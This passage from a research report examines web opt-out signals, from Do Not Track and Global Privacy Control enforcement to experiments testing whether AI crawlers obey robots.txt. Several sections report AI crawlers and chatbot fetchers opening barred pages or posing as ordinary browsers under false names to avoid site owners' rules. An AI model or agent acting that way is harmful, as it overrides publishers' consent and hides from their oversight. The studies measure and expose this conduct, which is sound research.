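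Apple removed the setting from Safari in early 2019 to stop trackers from using the signal for fingerprinting, which means recognising a browser by its combination of settings. Hoyt adds that so few people sent the signal that those who did were easier to pick out, although DuckDuckGo's figure suggests that they were not so few. Firefox removed the setting in 2025. Chrome still offered it in July 2026, judging by a slide in *An Overview of the History, Laws, and Technology Behind Opt-out Preference Signals* (Zimmeck, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026), a briefing for California's privacy regulator.

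### Four explanations for the failure

Advertisers and some engineers blamed Do Not Track's failure on Microsoft's decision to turn it on by default. That decision did give the industry a respectable reason to back out, but the dates don't support it as the main cause. A year before Microsoft announced it, no advertising network had agreed to respect the signal. Companies did not come back after Microsoft reversed the decision in 2015, and Twitter dropped its support in 2017.

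The second explanation is money. The University of Oxford's *Do Not Track* (2020) notes that many publishers, including news organisations, rely on advertising revenue and could not afford an outright ban on tracking. Suppose a publisher earns half as much from a visitor it may not track. If 23% of its visitors send the signal, honouring it costs the publisher about 11.5% of its advertising income, while rivals that ignore the signal lose nothing. This explains why almost nobody volunteered. It also fits the prisoner's dilemma better than the coordination problem, since a company that honoured the signal lost money whatever the others did.

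Privacy Badger, a browser add-on, tried to give companies a reason to honour Do Not Track. It blocked requests to companies that appeared to track its users and unblocked any that posted a promise to respect the signal. Advertisers largely ignored the offer. The add-on worked on the same principle as Internet Explorer's cookie rules, but it had far fewer users, so companies had much less to gain by complying.

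The companies that withdrew gave a third explanation, the absence of an agreed definition. Reddit wrote in its privacy policy that "there is no accepted standard for how a website should respond". This was true, but Medium and Pinterest honoured the signal without one. The working group also had more than seven years to agree on a definition, and its members disagreed largely because the definition would decide who lost money. I think the missing definition resulted from the conflict over revenue and then became an obstacle itself.

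The remaining explanation for Do Not Track's failure is that no law required sites to obey it. A California law in force since 2014 requires sites only to disclose how they respond to the signal, so a site that tracks everybody can comply by stating that it takes no action. DuckDuckGo published a draft bill in 2019 that would have made the signal binding, and Senator Josh Hawley introduced a similar one with support from two Democrats, but Congress did not act on either. Global Privacy Control, a later signal, did become binding under state law.

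### Global Privacy Control

*Technical Report* (2025), a paper about Google's proposals for private advertising, credits Global Privacy Control (GPC) to Ashkan Soltani of Georgetown Law and Sebastian Zimmeck of Wesleyan University. They developed it with browser makers, privacy groups and publishers including *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. A browser with GPC switched on adds the line "Sec-GPC: 1" to its requests. Technically, GPC works the same way as Do Not Track.

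The signal's meaning comes from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which lets residents forbid a business to sell or share their personal information. Selling includes any transfer for something of value, and sharing means passing data on, with or without payment, for advertising that follows people between sites. The law applies to companies that have at least $25 million in annual revenue, handle the data of 100,000 or more Californians, or earn more than half of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), as under the existing rules, such a business must treat the signal as a valid opt-out for that browser or device. It can't demand further information first, and the opt-out also covers profiles that don't carry the person's name.

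Global Privacy Control's demand is clearer and narrower than Do Not Track's. A shop may still record what a visitor looks at on its own pages. The regulations also settle the dispute over defaults by requiring the maker of the browser or add-on to make clear that the signal opts the user out. Fielding and Singer had allowed something similar for browsers that people install for privacy, but Internet Explorer was not one of them.

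A site that receives a GPC signal has to change what it sends to others. When a Californian opens a news page, the site can decline to load the advertising networks' code, or load it and pass on the opt-out in a short text called a privacy string. Pages load piece by piece, so if an advertising network's code loads before the software that manages consent, the network may already have collected the data and passed it to others. GPC avoids this in principle, since it arrives with the first request.

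By the end of 2025, ten states were due to require sites to honour GPC or a similar signal, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Navigating Global Privacy Control's Not-So-Simple Implementation*.

### How many sites obey

The largest academic test is *Websites' Global Privacy Control Compliance at Scale and over Time* (Hausladen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from Zimmeck's group at Wesleyan. They chose 11,708 sites, mostly with American traffic and advertising technology, and visited them with an automated browser in December 2023, February 2024 and April 2024. A VPN made the browser appear to be in Los Angeles. On each visit the software read the site's privacy strings, sent the GPC signal, reloaded the page and read the strings again. A site passed if every privacy string it used recorded an opt-out after the reload. The researchers compared the software's readings with their own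 on 100 sites and found no errors.

They looked only at sites with evidence of selling or sharing data, such as code from an advertising network. Of those that also used at least one privacy string, 44% passed in December, 43% in February and 45% in April. About 45% did not opt the visitor out through any of their strings. The remaining tenth signalled the opt-out to some partners but not others.

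These figures cover only sites that had a privacy string to read, which in April 2024 was 3,566 of the 9,760 sites that showed evidence of selling or sharing. The 1,620 that passed are 17% of the 9,760. The true rate of compliance could be higher, because some sites may stop the data flows without using a string, or lower, because an advertising network may ignore the string it receives. The 9,760 also include sites too small for the law to cover. Hausladen and colleagues estimated that in December 2023 the law covered between 47% and 62% of the sites with evidence of selling or sharing.

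Some of the failures were bugs. All 192 sites in the sample that used Raptive, a company that manages advertising for publishers, failed the test. When the researchers contacted Raptive, its staff found that the code checking for GPC ran too late on a new visitor's first page, and they fixed it. The fix would have raised the April opt-out rate from 15% to 36% for the newest type of privacy string, and from 45% to at most 51% overall. In another case, 41 newspaper sites belonging to Lee Enterprises ignored the signal in December, honoured it in February and ignored it again in April.

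The same study contains a small test of voluntary disclosure. GPC lets a site post a file declaring that it respects the signal. Fewer than 200 of the 11,708 sites had posted one. Almost all of these declared that they complied, but most had no privacy string that could confirm it.

An April 2026 survey by webXray, a firm run by a former Google privacy engineer, was less favourable. The Markup's *Websites break California privacy law at 'industrial scale,' survey finds* (2026) reports that webXray visited more than 7,000 popular sites from a Californian address with GPC switched on. The firm found that Google kept tracking in 86% of cases, Meta in 69% and Microsoft in 50%. According to webXray, Meta's code did not check for the signal. Google replied that the firm had misunderstood how its products work. Microsoft said some of its cookies serve operational purposes and may remain after a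 user opts out.

Microsoft's objection has some force. The law forbids selling and sharing data, and a cookie shows that a company could recognise the visitor but not what it did with the record. Pixel Envy's *WebXRay Audit Finds Opt-Out Tracking Requests Are Not Honoured* notes that WebXRay markets its tool to lawyers who bring privacy cases, so it also has a commercial interest. I would therefore treat its figures as an upper limit on violations. Hausladen and colleagues measured what sites tell their partners, which is closer to the legal duty but gives less evidence of the partners' behaviour.

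GPC reduces tracking. In their briefing, Zimmeck and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which turning it on cut the number of cookies the researchers called "intractable" by 30% on average. Do Not Track probably had no comparable effect, because the great majority of sites ignored it.

### Enforcement in California

The table lists cases in which California's attorney general or its privacy regulator, now called CalPrivacy, penalised a company for ignoring opt-out signals. Most of the penalties also cover other violations.

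| Company | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sephora | August 2022 | $1.2 million |
| Healthline | July 2025 | $1.55 million |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million |
| Disney | February 2026 | $2.75 million |
| PlayOn Sports | March 2026 | $1.1 million |
| FedEx | November 2026 | $2.975 million |
| Polaris | November 2026 | $910,986 |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million |

Besides taking complaints, CalPrivacy employs technologists who load a company's site and record what it sends. In one test of the website of Polaris, which makes off-road vehicles, they clicked "Decline All" and found that the click itself sent personal information to Meta. *CalPrivacy's Polaris Enforcement* (De La Torre, 2026) explains that some trackers directed the visitor's browser to a company that matched cookies with other companies, so the data spread further, and CalPrivacy counted at least five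 violations for each affected visit. The statute sets a basic maximum of $2,500 per violation, so a thousand such visits could in theory cost $12.5 million. Polaris paid less than a tenth of that, without admitting liability.

The FedEx case concerned a false statement as well as an ignored signal. CalPrivacy's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026) alleges that the company denied selling or sharing personal information while taking part in advertising that tracked people across sites. Nobody had brought that kind of case over P3P's compact policies. FedEx, Polaris and Hertz must now check their tracking technology every quarter. CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) reports that Hertz must also publish how many of its opt-out requests arrive by signal.

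Even so, a company that ignores the signal has run little risk. Eight cases in just over four years is fewer than two a year. In April 2024 Hausladen and colleagues found 1,946 sites that failed their test. If those belonged to 500 companies, each company had about a 0.4% chance of a public penalty in a given year. At the table's average penalty of $1.7 million, the expected loss is roughly $6,000 a year, probably much less than many of these companies earn from the data. This estimate leaves out legal fees, private lawsuits and settlements that regulators keep confidential. It is also becoming outdated, because six of the eight cases date from September 2025 or later. That month California, Colorado and Connecticut announced a joint investigation of companies that ignored GPC (Frankfurt Kurnit, *Joint State Action Raises Stakes for Global Privacy Control Compliance*, 2025).

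From January 2027 the California Opt Me Out Act will require browsers to offer an easy-to-use opt-out signal. Until now users have needed an add-on or a browser such as Firefox, Brave or DuckDuckGo. On 4 December 2026 CalPrivacy (2026) proposed rules that would name GPC expressly and oblige businesses to honour a signal before they deploy trackers that sell or share data. The public can comment until 20 January 2027. If as many people turn on GPC as once turned on Do Not Track, compliance will cost publishers and advertisers much more than it does today, and adherence may fall below current levels.

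### How much of the difference law explains

Many of the same companies have received both Do Not Track and GPC signals, so the two offer about as close to a controlled comparison as web history provides. Four prominent sites are recorded as having honoured Do Not Track, while about 45% of the sites that could be tested honoured GPC. But the two differ in more than their legal status, since GPC is a narrower request with a clearer meaning, and software for complying with it is widely available.

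But most of these advantages came from the law. The statute supplied the definitions that the W3C group had failed to agree on, and it limited the demand to selling and sharing. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, an industry body, designed the first of the privacy strings to meet California's requirements. As a small reward, the law also lets sites that honour automatic signals omit the "Do Not Sell" link from their home pages. The law therefore changed every term in the inequality, including the benefit and the cost.

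A legal duty alone was not enough. California's regulations have told businesses to treat such signals as opt-outs since 2020. *Usability and Enforceability of Global Privacy Control* (Zimmeck, Wang and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, found that only 12% of sites respected GPC in August 2022, the month of the Sephora settlement. Sixteen months later Hausladen and colleagues measured 44%. The two studies selected their sites differently, so the size of the rise is uncertain, and a change in the law in January 2023 may have contributed to it. Still, compliance was low about two years after the first rule and rose after the first penalty. P3P's history also suggests that enforcement matters, because regulators already had the power to punish false policies and didn't use it.

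Researchers lack a comparison of how sites treat Californians and people in states without such a law, which would settle the matter. But some companies apply California's rules everywhere. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, which tracked opt-out links and not the signal, found that some sites showed the link in every state it examined, while many others covered by the law offered no opt-out at all.

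I think law accounts for most of the rise from a handful of sites to nearly half of those tested. Weak enforcement and faulty software probably explain much of the remaining gap, and fines can reduce software faults only by persuading companies to test what they install. The evidence is strongest for the part of the system that outsiders can inspect. Hausladen and colleagues suggest testing whether an advertising network really stops using the data by putting products in an online shopping basket with GPC switched on and watching whether adverts for them appear on other sites. In the talks on AI preference signals, Doty, Null and Knodel argued in *Position paper for IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* that opt-outs can work if they are standardised and somebody can hold companies to account. But publishers have no obvious equivalent of the shopping-basket test for AI training.

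## Controlled experiments on whether crawlers obey robots.txt

A website owner can change the site's robots.txt file and check the server log to see whether crawlers respond. That makes robots.txt the easiest of the web's voluntary protocols to test, and three research teams published tests in 2025. They found that the largest AI companies' own crawlers mostly obeyed a complete ban, but their results differed for a few important crawlers, including the one that fetches pages for ChatGPT's users.

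### One university website, four versions of the file

Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test, reported in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*. Support staff at a Duke University site with heavy crawler traffic installed four versions of robots.txt, one after another, for two weeks each. The first, in January 2025, was the university's usual file, which closed only three small areas and served as the baseline. The second added a crawl delay, a request that crawlers wait 30 seconds between pages. The third limited crawlers to addresses beginning with /page-data/, and the fourth barred them from the whole site. The last two versions exempted eight crawlers, mostly from search engines such as Google and Bing, to keep the university visible in search results. The site received between 111,000 and 120,000 visits under each version.

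Kim and colleagues scored each crawler's compliance with each rule from 0 to 1. For the crawl delay, the score is the share of gaps between a visitor's requests that last at least 30 seconds. For the restricted paths, it is the share of requests that go to /page-data/ or to robots.txt, which crawlers may always fetch. Under the full ban, only requests for robots.txt count as compliant, so a crawler that fetches that file 14 times and makes six other requests scores 0.7.

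Average compliance, weighted by how often each crawler visited, was 0.618 for the crawl delay, 0.314 for the restricted paths and 0.261 for the full ban. Kim and colleagues concluded that crawlers comply less as the rules get stricter. Individual crawlers varied widely.

| Crawler | Purpose | Crawl delay | Restricted paths | Full ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot (OpenAI) | Training data | 0.634 | 0.305 | 1.000 |
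| ClaudeBot (Anthropic) | Training data | 0.480 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-User (OpenAI) | User-initiated fetches | 0.910 | 0.131 | 1.000 |
| PerplexityBot (Perplexity) | AI search | 0.933 | 0.900 | 0.202 |
| Applebot (Apple) | Search and Siri | 0.841 | 0.444 | 0.043 |
| Bytespider (ByteDance) | Training data | 0.398 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Headless Chrome | Browser run by a program, operator unknown | 0.036 | 0.278 | 0.011 |

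The overall averages are a poor measure of AI companies' compliance because they also include link previewers, scraping libraries and many other tools. Crawlers that collect AI training data averaged 0.771 under the full ban, about three times the average for all crawlers and their best score on any of the three rules.

### What the ratios can and cannot show

A high score on the crawl delay doesn't mean that the rule had any effect, because many crawlers already waited 30 seconds between pages before the rule appeared, and a visitor that made only one request automatically scored 1. Kim and colleagues also compared each crawler's behaviour with the baseline, which weakens their headline finding. Of the 27 crawlers they compared, six slowed down significantly when the crawl delay appeared. Twelve moved significantly towards compliance under the restricted paths, and twelve under the full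 ban. The stricter rules affected more crawlers than the mild one, but they also left more room for change, since few crawlers would have met them by accident. Some of the changes were tiny. Go-http-client, a programming tool, improved significantly under the full ban but still scored only 0.012.

The full-ban ratio also has a fault, because it depends on how often a crawler reads robots.txt. Suppose two crawlers each take six forbidden pages. The one that reads the file every day for a fortnight scores 0.7, as in the example above, while the one that reads it once scores 1/7, or 0.14. The analysis also dropped crawlers that made fewer than five requests under any version, so a crawler that read the ban once and never came back may not appear. A score of 1.000 still shows that the crawler took no pages, but scores in the middle are hard to interpret.

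Nine of the 34 crawlers in the crawl-delay test never requested robots.txt, nor did 15 of the 47 in each of the stricter tests. Slack's image fetcher scored 0.98 on the crawl delay without requesting the file. Microsoft's link previewer never requested it either, and scored 0 under the ban. A crawler that never requests the file needs a different remedy from one that requests it and disobeys.

In a separate check on three other sites, fewer than 40% of AI assistants and AI search crawlers re-read robots.txt at least once a week. A crawler that didn't visit during a given week also failed the check, so the result is weaker evidence of noncompliance than it seems.

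The four versions also ran one after another on a single site, with no control site, even though some crawlers' traffic swings sharply from week to week. The search-engine category scored only 0.186 under the full ban, but the lowest score for any individually listed search crawler was 0.363. The category average may therefore include search engines that the file allowed in. Search engines made about a third of the requests behind the 0.261 average, so that figure may be too low.

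### Two small sites that barred everyone from the start

Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, avoided some of these problems by building two websites. One barred all crawlers with an asterisk in its robots.txt, and the other barred AI crawlers by name. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages, then waited from September 2024 to March 2025 for crawlers to visit.

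Nine AI crawlers visited, and seven obeyed robots.txt: GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot, Applebot, Meta-ExternalAgent, OpenAI's search crawler OAI-SearchBot, and CCBot, run by Common Crawl, a non-profit whose free copies of the web many AI developers use for training. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading the file. The researchers had not asked ChatGPT to visit and could not explain why it did.

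The ban was in place from the first day, so no crawler could have been working from an older, more permissive version of the file. But the sites held only basic text and images, so the companies gave up almost nothing by obeying. They had more to gain by disobeying on Duke's busy site.

In November 2024 Liu and colleagues also prompted AI assistants to open the barred pages. ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt and did not open the pages. The researchers then tested custom GPTs, which outside developers build and offer in ChatGPT's store. Among the 5,000 most popular, they found 23 crawlers run by other companies. One obeyed, one tried to read the file but had a bug, one usually skipped it and 20 never requested it. OpenAI's promise covered its own crawler but not those used by custom GPTs, though as the store's owner it could have required them to comply.

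### What artists expect

Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists who share their work online, about two thirds of whom consider themselves professionals. They recruited through artists' own networks, so people who worry about AI are probably over-represented. Of the 203, 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it, yet 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it. One artist asked why companies would heed "a polite notice on a website" when copyright hadn't stopped them.

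The experiments suggest that this distrust was about right for the assistants built by outsiders but too broad for the big companies' training crawlers. Many artists also hadn't published a request for crawlers to obey. Of 38 who knew about robots.txt and had their own websites, 27 had never used it, most often because they didn't know how, and nine had no control over the file. In a separate sample of 1,182 artists' websites, more than three quarters used one of eight hosting companies, most of which don't let customers edit robots.txt. Squarespace offers a switch that adds AI crawlers to the file, but only 49 of its 293 artists had turned it on. Squarespace described the switch with the promise that "your site won't be scanned to train AI models", although it only edits robots.txt.

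A crawler visit that looks like a violation may result from a mistake in the site's own robots.txt file. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, by Cui, Zha and colleagues, reports that weather.com tried to bar GPTBot by writing an asterisk after "Disallow" where the format needs a slash. A widely used program for reading such files interpreted the line as permission to fetch everything. The same mistake appeared in 74 of the 42,930 files that named AI crawlers.

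### Did ChatGPT open the closed page?

Cui and colleagues catalogued 18 crawlers linked to AI companies but tested only four of them on live pages. On 28 March 2025 they asked ChatGPT to summarise a page on their site, in a directory that robots.txt disallowed for ChatGPT-User. According to the server's log, ChatGPT-User requested robots.txt and the disallowed page in the same second. At the time, OpenAI stated in its documentation that this crawler respected robots.txt.

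The other probe used five commercial sites that barred ChatGPT-User, among them Amazon, Billboard and Rotten Tomatoes. In May 2024 Cui and colleagues asked ChatGPT 20 questions about current prices or rankings on each site, and it answered between 36% and 60% correctly, depending on the site. One of the five, a shop selling security cameras, also barred the crawlers of Perplexity, Cohere and You.com. ChatGPT got 60% of that shop's prices right and Perplexity 56%, while Cohere and You.com got none. Cui and colleagues treated the correct answers as violations.

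That inference is weaker evidence than the log entry, because an assistant can get a price from a search engine's copy of a page without contacting the shop's server, and only the shop's log would show whether it had. A later experiment makes this explanation plausible. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (Seiden, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that 10 of 18 chatbots repeated text that only a search engine's crawler had received.

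The three teams appear to contradict each other about ChatGPT-User. It obeyed robots.txt when Liu and colleagues prompted it, and it scored a perfect 1.000 under Duke's full ban. Yet it opened a page that Cui and colleagues had closed, and it scored 0.131 under Duke's restricted paths, no better than before the rule existed. It may have respected bans on whole sites and ignored bans on parts of them, which would explain all four results. None of the teams tested this, and the evidence from Cui and colleagues is a single logged visit. The explanation would also apply only to 2024 and early 2025, since OpenAI has changed its policy on user-initiated fetches.

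### What memorised sentences can prove

Outsiders can't observe how AI companies train their models, so Cui and colleagues tested finished models for memorised text. They collected 2,622 sentences from 14 websites that barred the relevant AI crawlers, keeping only sentences that Google found in at most one place. They gave a model one sentence from an article and asked for the next. They counted that next sentence as memorised if the wording of the model's answer scored at least 0.83 out of 1 for similarity to the original.

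They reported 382 memorised sentences for commercial models and 93 for openly available ones, but their model-by-model counts add up to 305 and 83. Both pairs of totals combine hits from several models, each of which saw only some of the 2,622 sentences, so they are not shares of that number. Six of the seven models each saw 1,796 sentences. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro reproduced 112 of them (6.2%), Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 95 (5.3%), OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 65 (3.6%) and Cohere's Command R 33 (1.8%).

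Even if all these matches are genuine, they don't show that a company's crawler broke the rules. The sentences that those six models were exposed to date from before 10 May 2023. OpenAI announced GPTBot in August 2023, and Google introduced its opt-out name, Google-Extended, in September. Sites couldn't bar either by name before then, so a company that copied the text earlier didn't ignore such a request. The seventh model, GPT-2, came out in February 2019, more than four years before GPTBot.

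AI developers can also get a site's text without crawling it themselves. Cui and colleagues found 1,583 sites that barred GPTBot completely but gave Common Crawl's crawler full access, so OpenAI could have obtained their text from Common Crawl. Developers can also buy data from brokers or license it from platforms. FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, contained 197,151 pages from 75 of 108 sites whose terms or policies forbid AI training. Many of those sites had never put the ban in robots.txt.

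The test may also have made matches too easy for the commercial models. Their prompt listed the words of the target sentence and told the model to use them, so a model could score well by putting the words in a sensible order. Cui and colleagues checked for false matches using an open model whose training data they knew, and found none. But they tested open models with a different procedure, which steered the model's choice of words directly. The sample was also narrow, because 13 of the 14 sites belong to one American media group, Advance, which owns the magazine publisher Condé Nast and a chain of local news sites.

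The memorisation test shows that barring a crawler may not keep a site's text out of a model. The text can reach the model through anyone who copies, sells or shares it, so the test can't measure whether any one crawler obeys robots.txt.

### Promises compared with behaviour

The table sets the AI crawlers' public promises, as the researchers recorded them, against the results under a complete ban.

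| Crawler | Promise to obey robots.txt | Kim and colleagues: full-ban score | Liu and colleagues: own sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPTBot | Yes | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| ClaudeBot | Yes | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| Amazonbot | Yes | 1.000 | Obeyed |
| CCBot | Yes | No score | Obeyed |
| OAI-SearchBot | Yes | No score | Obeyed |
| ChatGPT-User | Yes, at the time | 1.000 | Obeyed when prompted; one unprompted visit without reading the file |
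| Applebot | Yes | 0.043 | Obeyed |
| Meta-ExternalAgent | None found | No score | Obeyed |
| PerplexityBot | Sources disagree | 0.202 | Did not visit |
| Bytespider | No | 0.028 | Disobeyed |

Crawlers were more likely to obey robots.txt if their operators had promised they would. Kim and colleagues list full-ban scores for 28 crawlers of all kinds. Operators had made the promise for 18 of them, and 11 of those scored above 0.9, while none of the ten without a known promise scored above 0.4. The promise probably didn't cause the good behaviour, since a company that intends to obey has every reason to say so. Nor was it a guarantee, as the other seven crawlers with a promise scored badly. Three of those seven, including Microsoft's and Skype's previewers, fetch a page to build a preview when someone shares a link, and their operators may not regard that as crawling.

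Apple may have a better excuse for Applebot, another of the seven. It tells site owners that if a robots.txt file names Googlebot but not Applebot, Applebot will follow Googlebot's rules. Duke's file named Googlebot, didn't mention Applebot, and gave Googlebot access to almost the whole site. Liu and colleagues' sites had no such permission for Googlebot, and Applebot stayed out. If this is the reason, Applebot's poor score reflects Apple's choice of which rule to follow. That choice still departs from the official specification, which requires a crawler that the file doesn't name to follow the rules under the asterisk.

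Kim and colleagues report that Perplexity did not promise that PerplexityBot would respect robots.txt, while Liu and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both report that it did. They may disagree because Perplexity runs two crawlers. PerplexityBot builds its search index, and Perplexity-User opens pages when a user asks a question. Liu's and Cui's teams both note that Perplexity exempted only Perplexity-User from robots.txt. If they are right, Perplexity broke its promise when PerplexityBot scored 0.202 under Duke's full ban, although it had scored 0.900 on the restricted paths two weeks earlier.

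Meta's documentation said that Meta-ExternalFetcher, its crawler that acts for users, might ignore robots.txt. Liu and colleagues never saw that name. Meta's assistant instead identified itself as FacebookExternalHit or Meta-ExternalAgent, names that Meta also used when collecting training data. The assistant obeyed the ban, but site owners could not tell it apart from the training crawler, so they could not admit one and block the other.

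The theory predicted that search crawlers would obey robots.txt more readily than training crawlers, because search engines benefit from good relations with the sites they index. These experiments don't support that prediction, since GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which gather training data, took nothing from the barred sites. A training crawler loses little by skipping one site when Common Crawl or a licence may supply similar text, and OpenAI and Anthropic had both promised to obey under crawler names that any site owner could look up in a log. The evidence better fits the prediction about visible violations, which came with a warning that crawlers might change their names to avoid being seen.

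### Crawlers under false names

All these results depend on the user agent, the name a program gives with each request, which an operator can fake. Kim and colleagues looked for impostors by checking which company's network each request came from. If more than 90% of the requests under a crawler's name came from one network, they treated requests from any other as probable fakes. For example, 99.76% of requests under GPTBot's name came from Microsoft's network.

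Kim and colleagues found signs that impostors were posing as 18 crawlers, but few requests looked suspicious: 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 and 381 of Baiduspider's 15,132. Googlebot met the crawl delay only about 65% of the time, and they wondered whether impostors were the reason. The suspicious requests were only 0.4% of Googlebot's total, too few to have had that effect. More likely, the reason is that the crawl delay isn't part of the official protocol, so Googlebot didn't have to follow it.

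The method can also undercount impostors. Most of ClaudeBot's traffic came from Amazon's cloud, where anyone can rent a server, so an impostor there would look genuine. The university's security tools had already blocked some fakes, and an ordinary site may receive more of them.

A crawler that poses as an ordinary web browser is harder to find because it isn't on the list of named crawlers. In 2026 the Duke group and Liu found a way to identify some of these. Seiden and colleagues built 20 websites about invented people and companies and served a different version to each visitor. Two crawlers might, for example, read different birthplaces for the same painter. If a chatbot later gave one of those birthplaces, the researchers knew which crawler's copy it had used. In March and April 2026 they questioned 22 chatbots, and 18 repeated details from the sites.

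Six of the 18 used details that the sites had served to a visitor identifying itself as an ordinary browser. Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, appeared to switch between many such names. Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, relied on two browser names and on Google's crawler. Site owners can't write a rule for a crawler whose name they don't know, and those who rely on server logs will count its visits as human. Figures on how often named crawlers obey robots.txt therefore describe the better-behaved part of the industry.

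Seiden and colleagues then took ten of the sites offline and put a complete ban in robots.txt on the other ten. They asked the chatbots again one and two weeks later. Twelve of the 18 still returned details from both groups, and only Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, stopped for both. The chatbots or the search engines behind them had stored copies before the ban, so this is not evidence of disobedience. Three other chatbots, from Meta, Amazon and IBM, returned details from the barred sites but not from the offline ones. Their crawlers may have kept visiting despite the ban, or their software may check that a page still loads before using a stored copy. Seiden and colleagues caution that their results don't prove that any crawler broke the rules. They left a clearer test, using sites that bar crawlers from the first day, to future work.

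Stored copies also limit what can be learned from a server's log. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (2026), a study of AI search agents, notes that these agents reuse a processed page across users' accounts, so one logged request may contribute to many answers.

In the most prominent accusation of disguise, Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, reported in August 2025 that Perplexity had used undeclared names to fetch pages from sites that barred its declared crawler. Seiden and colleagues cite press coverage of the accusation as an example of a faked user agent. Cloudflare's report isn't a controlled experiment like those the university teams ran, but it raises the possibility that counting violations only under PerplexityBot's own name would understate how often Perplexity ignores robots.txt.

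*Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that between a fifth and a quarter of sites refuse an AI agent that declares itself, mostly because a few companies that filter traffic for them reject the name. The agent cannot prove that the name is its own, whereas the same sites admit an Anthropic fetcher whose identity they can verify. If an agent can get a page under a false name but not under its true one, its developer gains by hiding its identity, unless someone can detect and penalise this.

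US courts have not yet imposed that penalty. In August 2026 a federal appeals court threw out a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent working inside its customers' accounts. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) reports that the dispute centred on the developer's decision not to identify the agent in its user-agent string. Such rulings don't usually settle a case, but this one left the retailer without a court order to keep the agent out.

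## Traffic logs and the dispute over which requests robots.txt covers

The 2025 experiments tested crawlers on a handful of sites. Companies that monitor bots for publishers can watch thousands, but their results seem to conflict. TollBit found that 30% of AI bots' page requests in late 2025 went against robots.txt, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, while Known Agents, in *The Agentic Web Index*, reports that bots follow the file 98.5% of the time. Part of the gap comes from what each company counts. There is also a dispute over whether robots.txt applies when an AI assistant opens a page to answer a user's question.

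### What TollBit's percentages count

TollBit sells publishers a paywall for bots. When a bot without the publisher's permission requests an article, the software can send it to a page that lists a price. The company also analyses its customers' traffic in a regular report, *State of the Bots*. The figures from late 2024 and 2025 come from the report's second-quarter 2025 edition and Digiday's article. The European figure for 2026 comes from Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot*.

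| Period | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 3.3% | All AI bots' requests |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 13.26% | All AI bots' requests |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 30% | All AI bots' requests |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 42% | Requests by ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's fetcher for users |
| First half of 2026 | About 15% | Identified AI page fetchers on European sites |

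The 2026 figure covers one region and one type of bot, and Search Engine Journal describes it as a share of fetchers, not of requests, so the figures do not show that violations rose to 30% and then halved. If three of 20 fetchers visiting European sites opened barred pages, the result would be 15% even if those three made nearly all the requests. In the same data, ChatGPT-User, ByteDance's Bytespider and a bot called Youbot each reached barred pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them.

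The rise from 3.3% to 30% is also hard to interpret, because a change in the mix of bots can raise the overall rate even if no bot changes its behaviour. Suppose training crawlers break the rules in 2% of their requests and assistants' fetchers in 40%. If fetchers make a tenth of all requests, the overall rate is 5.8%. If they make half, it is 21%. Digiday reports a shift towards fetchers between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, when training crawls fell by about 15% and fetches for AI answers rose by about 33%. But on these invented rates, starting from an even split, that shift would raise the overall rate only from 21% to 25%. It therefore probably explains some of the rise from 13% to 30%, but not most of it.

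The rate can also rise because publishers write more rules, since a bot that never reads robots.txt will then break more of them. TollBit describes the growth in rules during the second quarter of 2025 as modest. By June, 73% of a fixed group of its customers already barred GPTBot, and 81% barred Common Crawl's crawler. But TollBit was gaining customers around the world, and blocking varies by region. Only 13.5% of its Asia-Pacific sites barred GPTBot, compared with 52.5% in the United States. A change in the mix of customers could therefore move the overall rate in either direction.

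The number of robots.txt violations TollBit records for a bot depends partly on how many sites bar that bot. In the first half of 2026, 9% of European sites barred Claude-User, Anthropic's fetcher for users, compared with 26% in North America. If Claude-User ignored robots.txt completely and spread 1,000 requests evenly over each region's sites, TollBit would record about 90 violations in Europe and 260 in North America. A newer fetcher that no site names in its robots.txt would have few violations, all at sites that use the asterisk to bar every crawler. As PPC Land (2026), a marketing trade publication, points out, a low count may show only that a bot is obscure.

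TollBit's figures can also be too low, because they leave out scraping companies hired by AI developers, as well as agents that pass for ordinary browsers. In 2025 TollBit also recorded about 45 million requests from a program identified only as "Google", a name that is missing from Google's published list of crawlers and that few site owners would have thought to write a rule for. The requests appeared when TollBit's staff asked Gemini, Google's assistant, about a site.

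Assistants also differ in how long they reuse a stored copy of a page. TollBit built web pages showing a code that changed every second, then asked chatbots for the latest code hundreds of times to find out when each had last read the page. ChatGPT reused a copy for about 30 minutes and shared it across accounts. Gemini reused one for about 15 minutes within a single account. Claude was still returning its first copy when the test ended after 16 days. Claude could therefore answer as many questions as ChatGPT from a given page and appear in the site's log far less often.

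TollBit has a commercial reason to show that robots.txt fails, since publishers that trust the file have less need for a paywall. That doesn't make its counts wrong, but it uses a broad definition. TollBit counts any request for a barred address as a bypass, whatever the bot's operator has promised and even if the paywall turns the bot away.

### How Known Agents can report 98.5%

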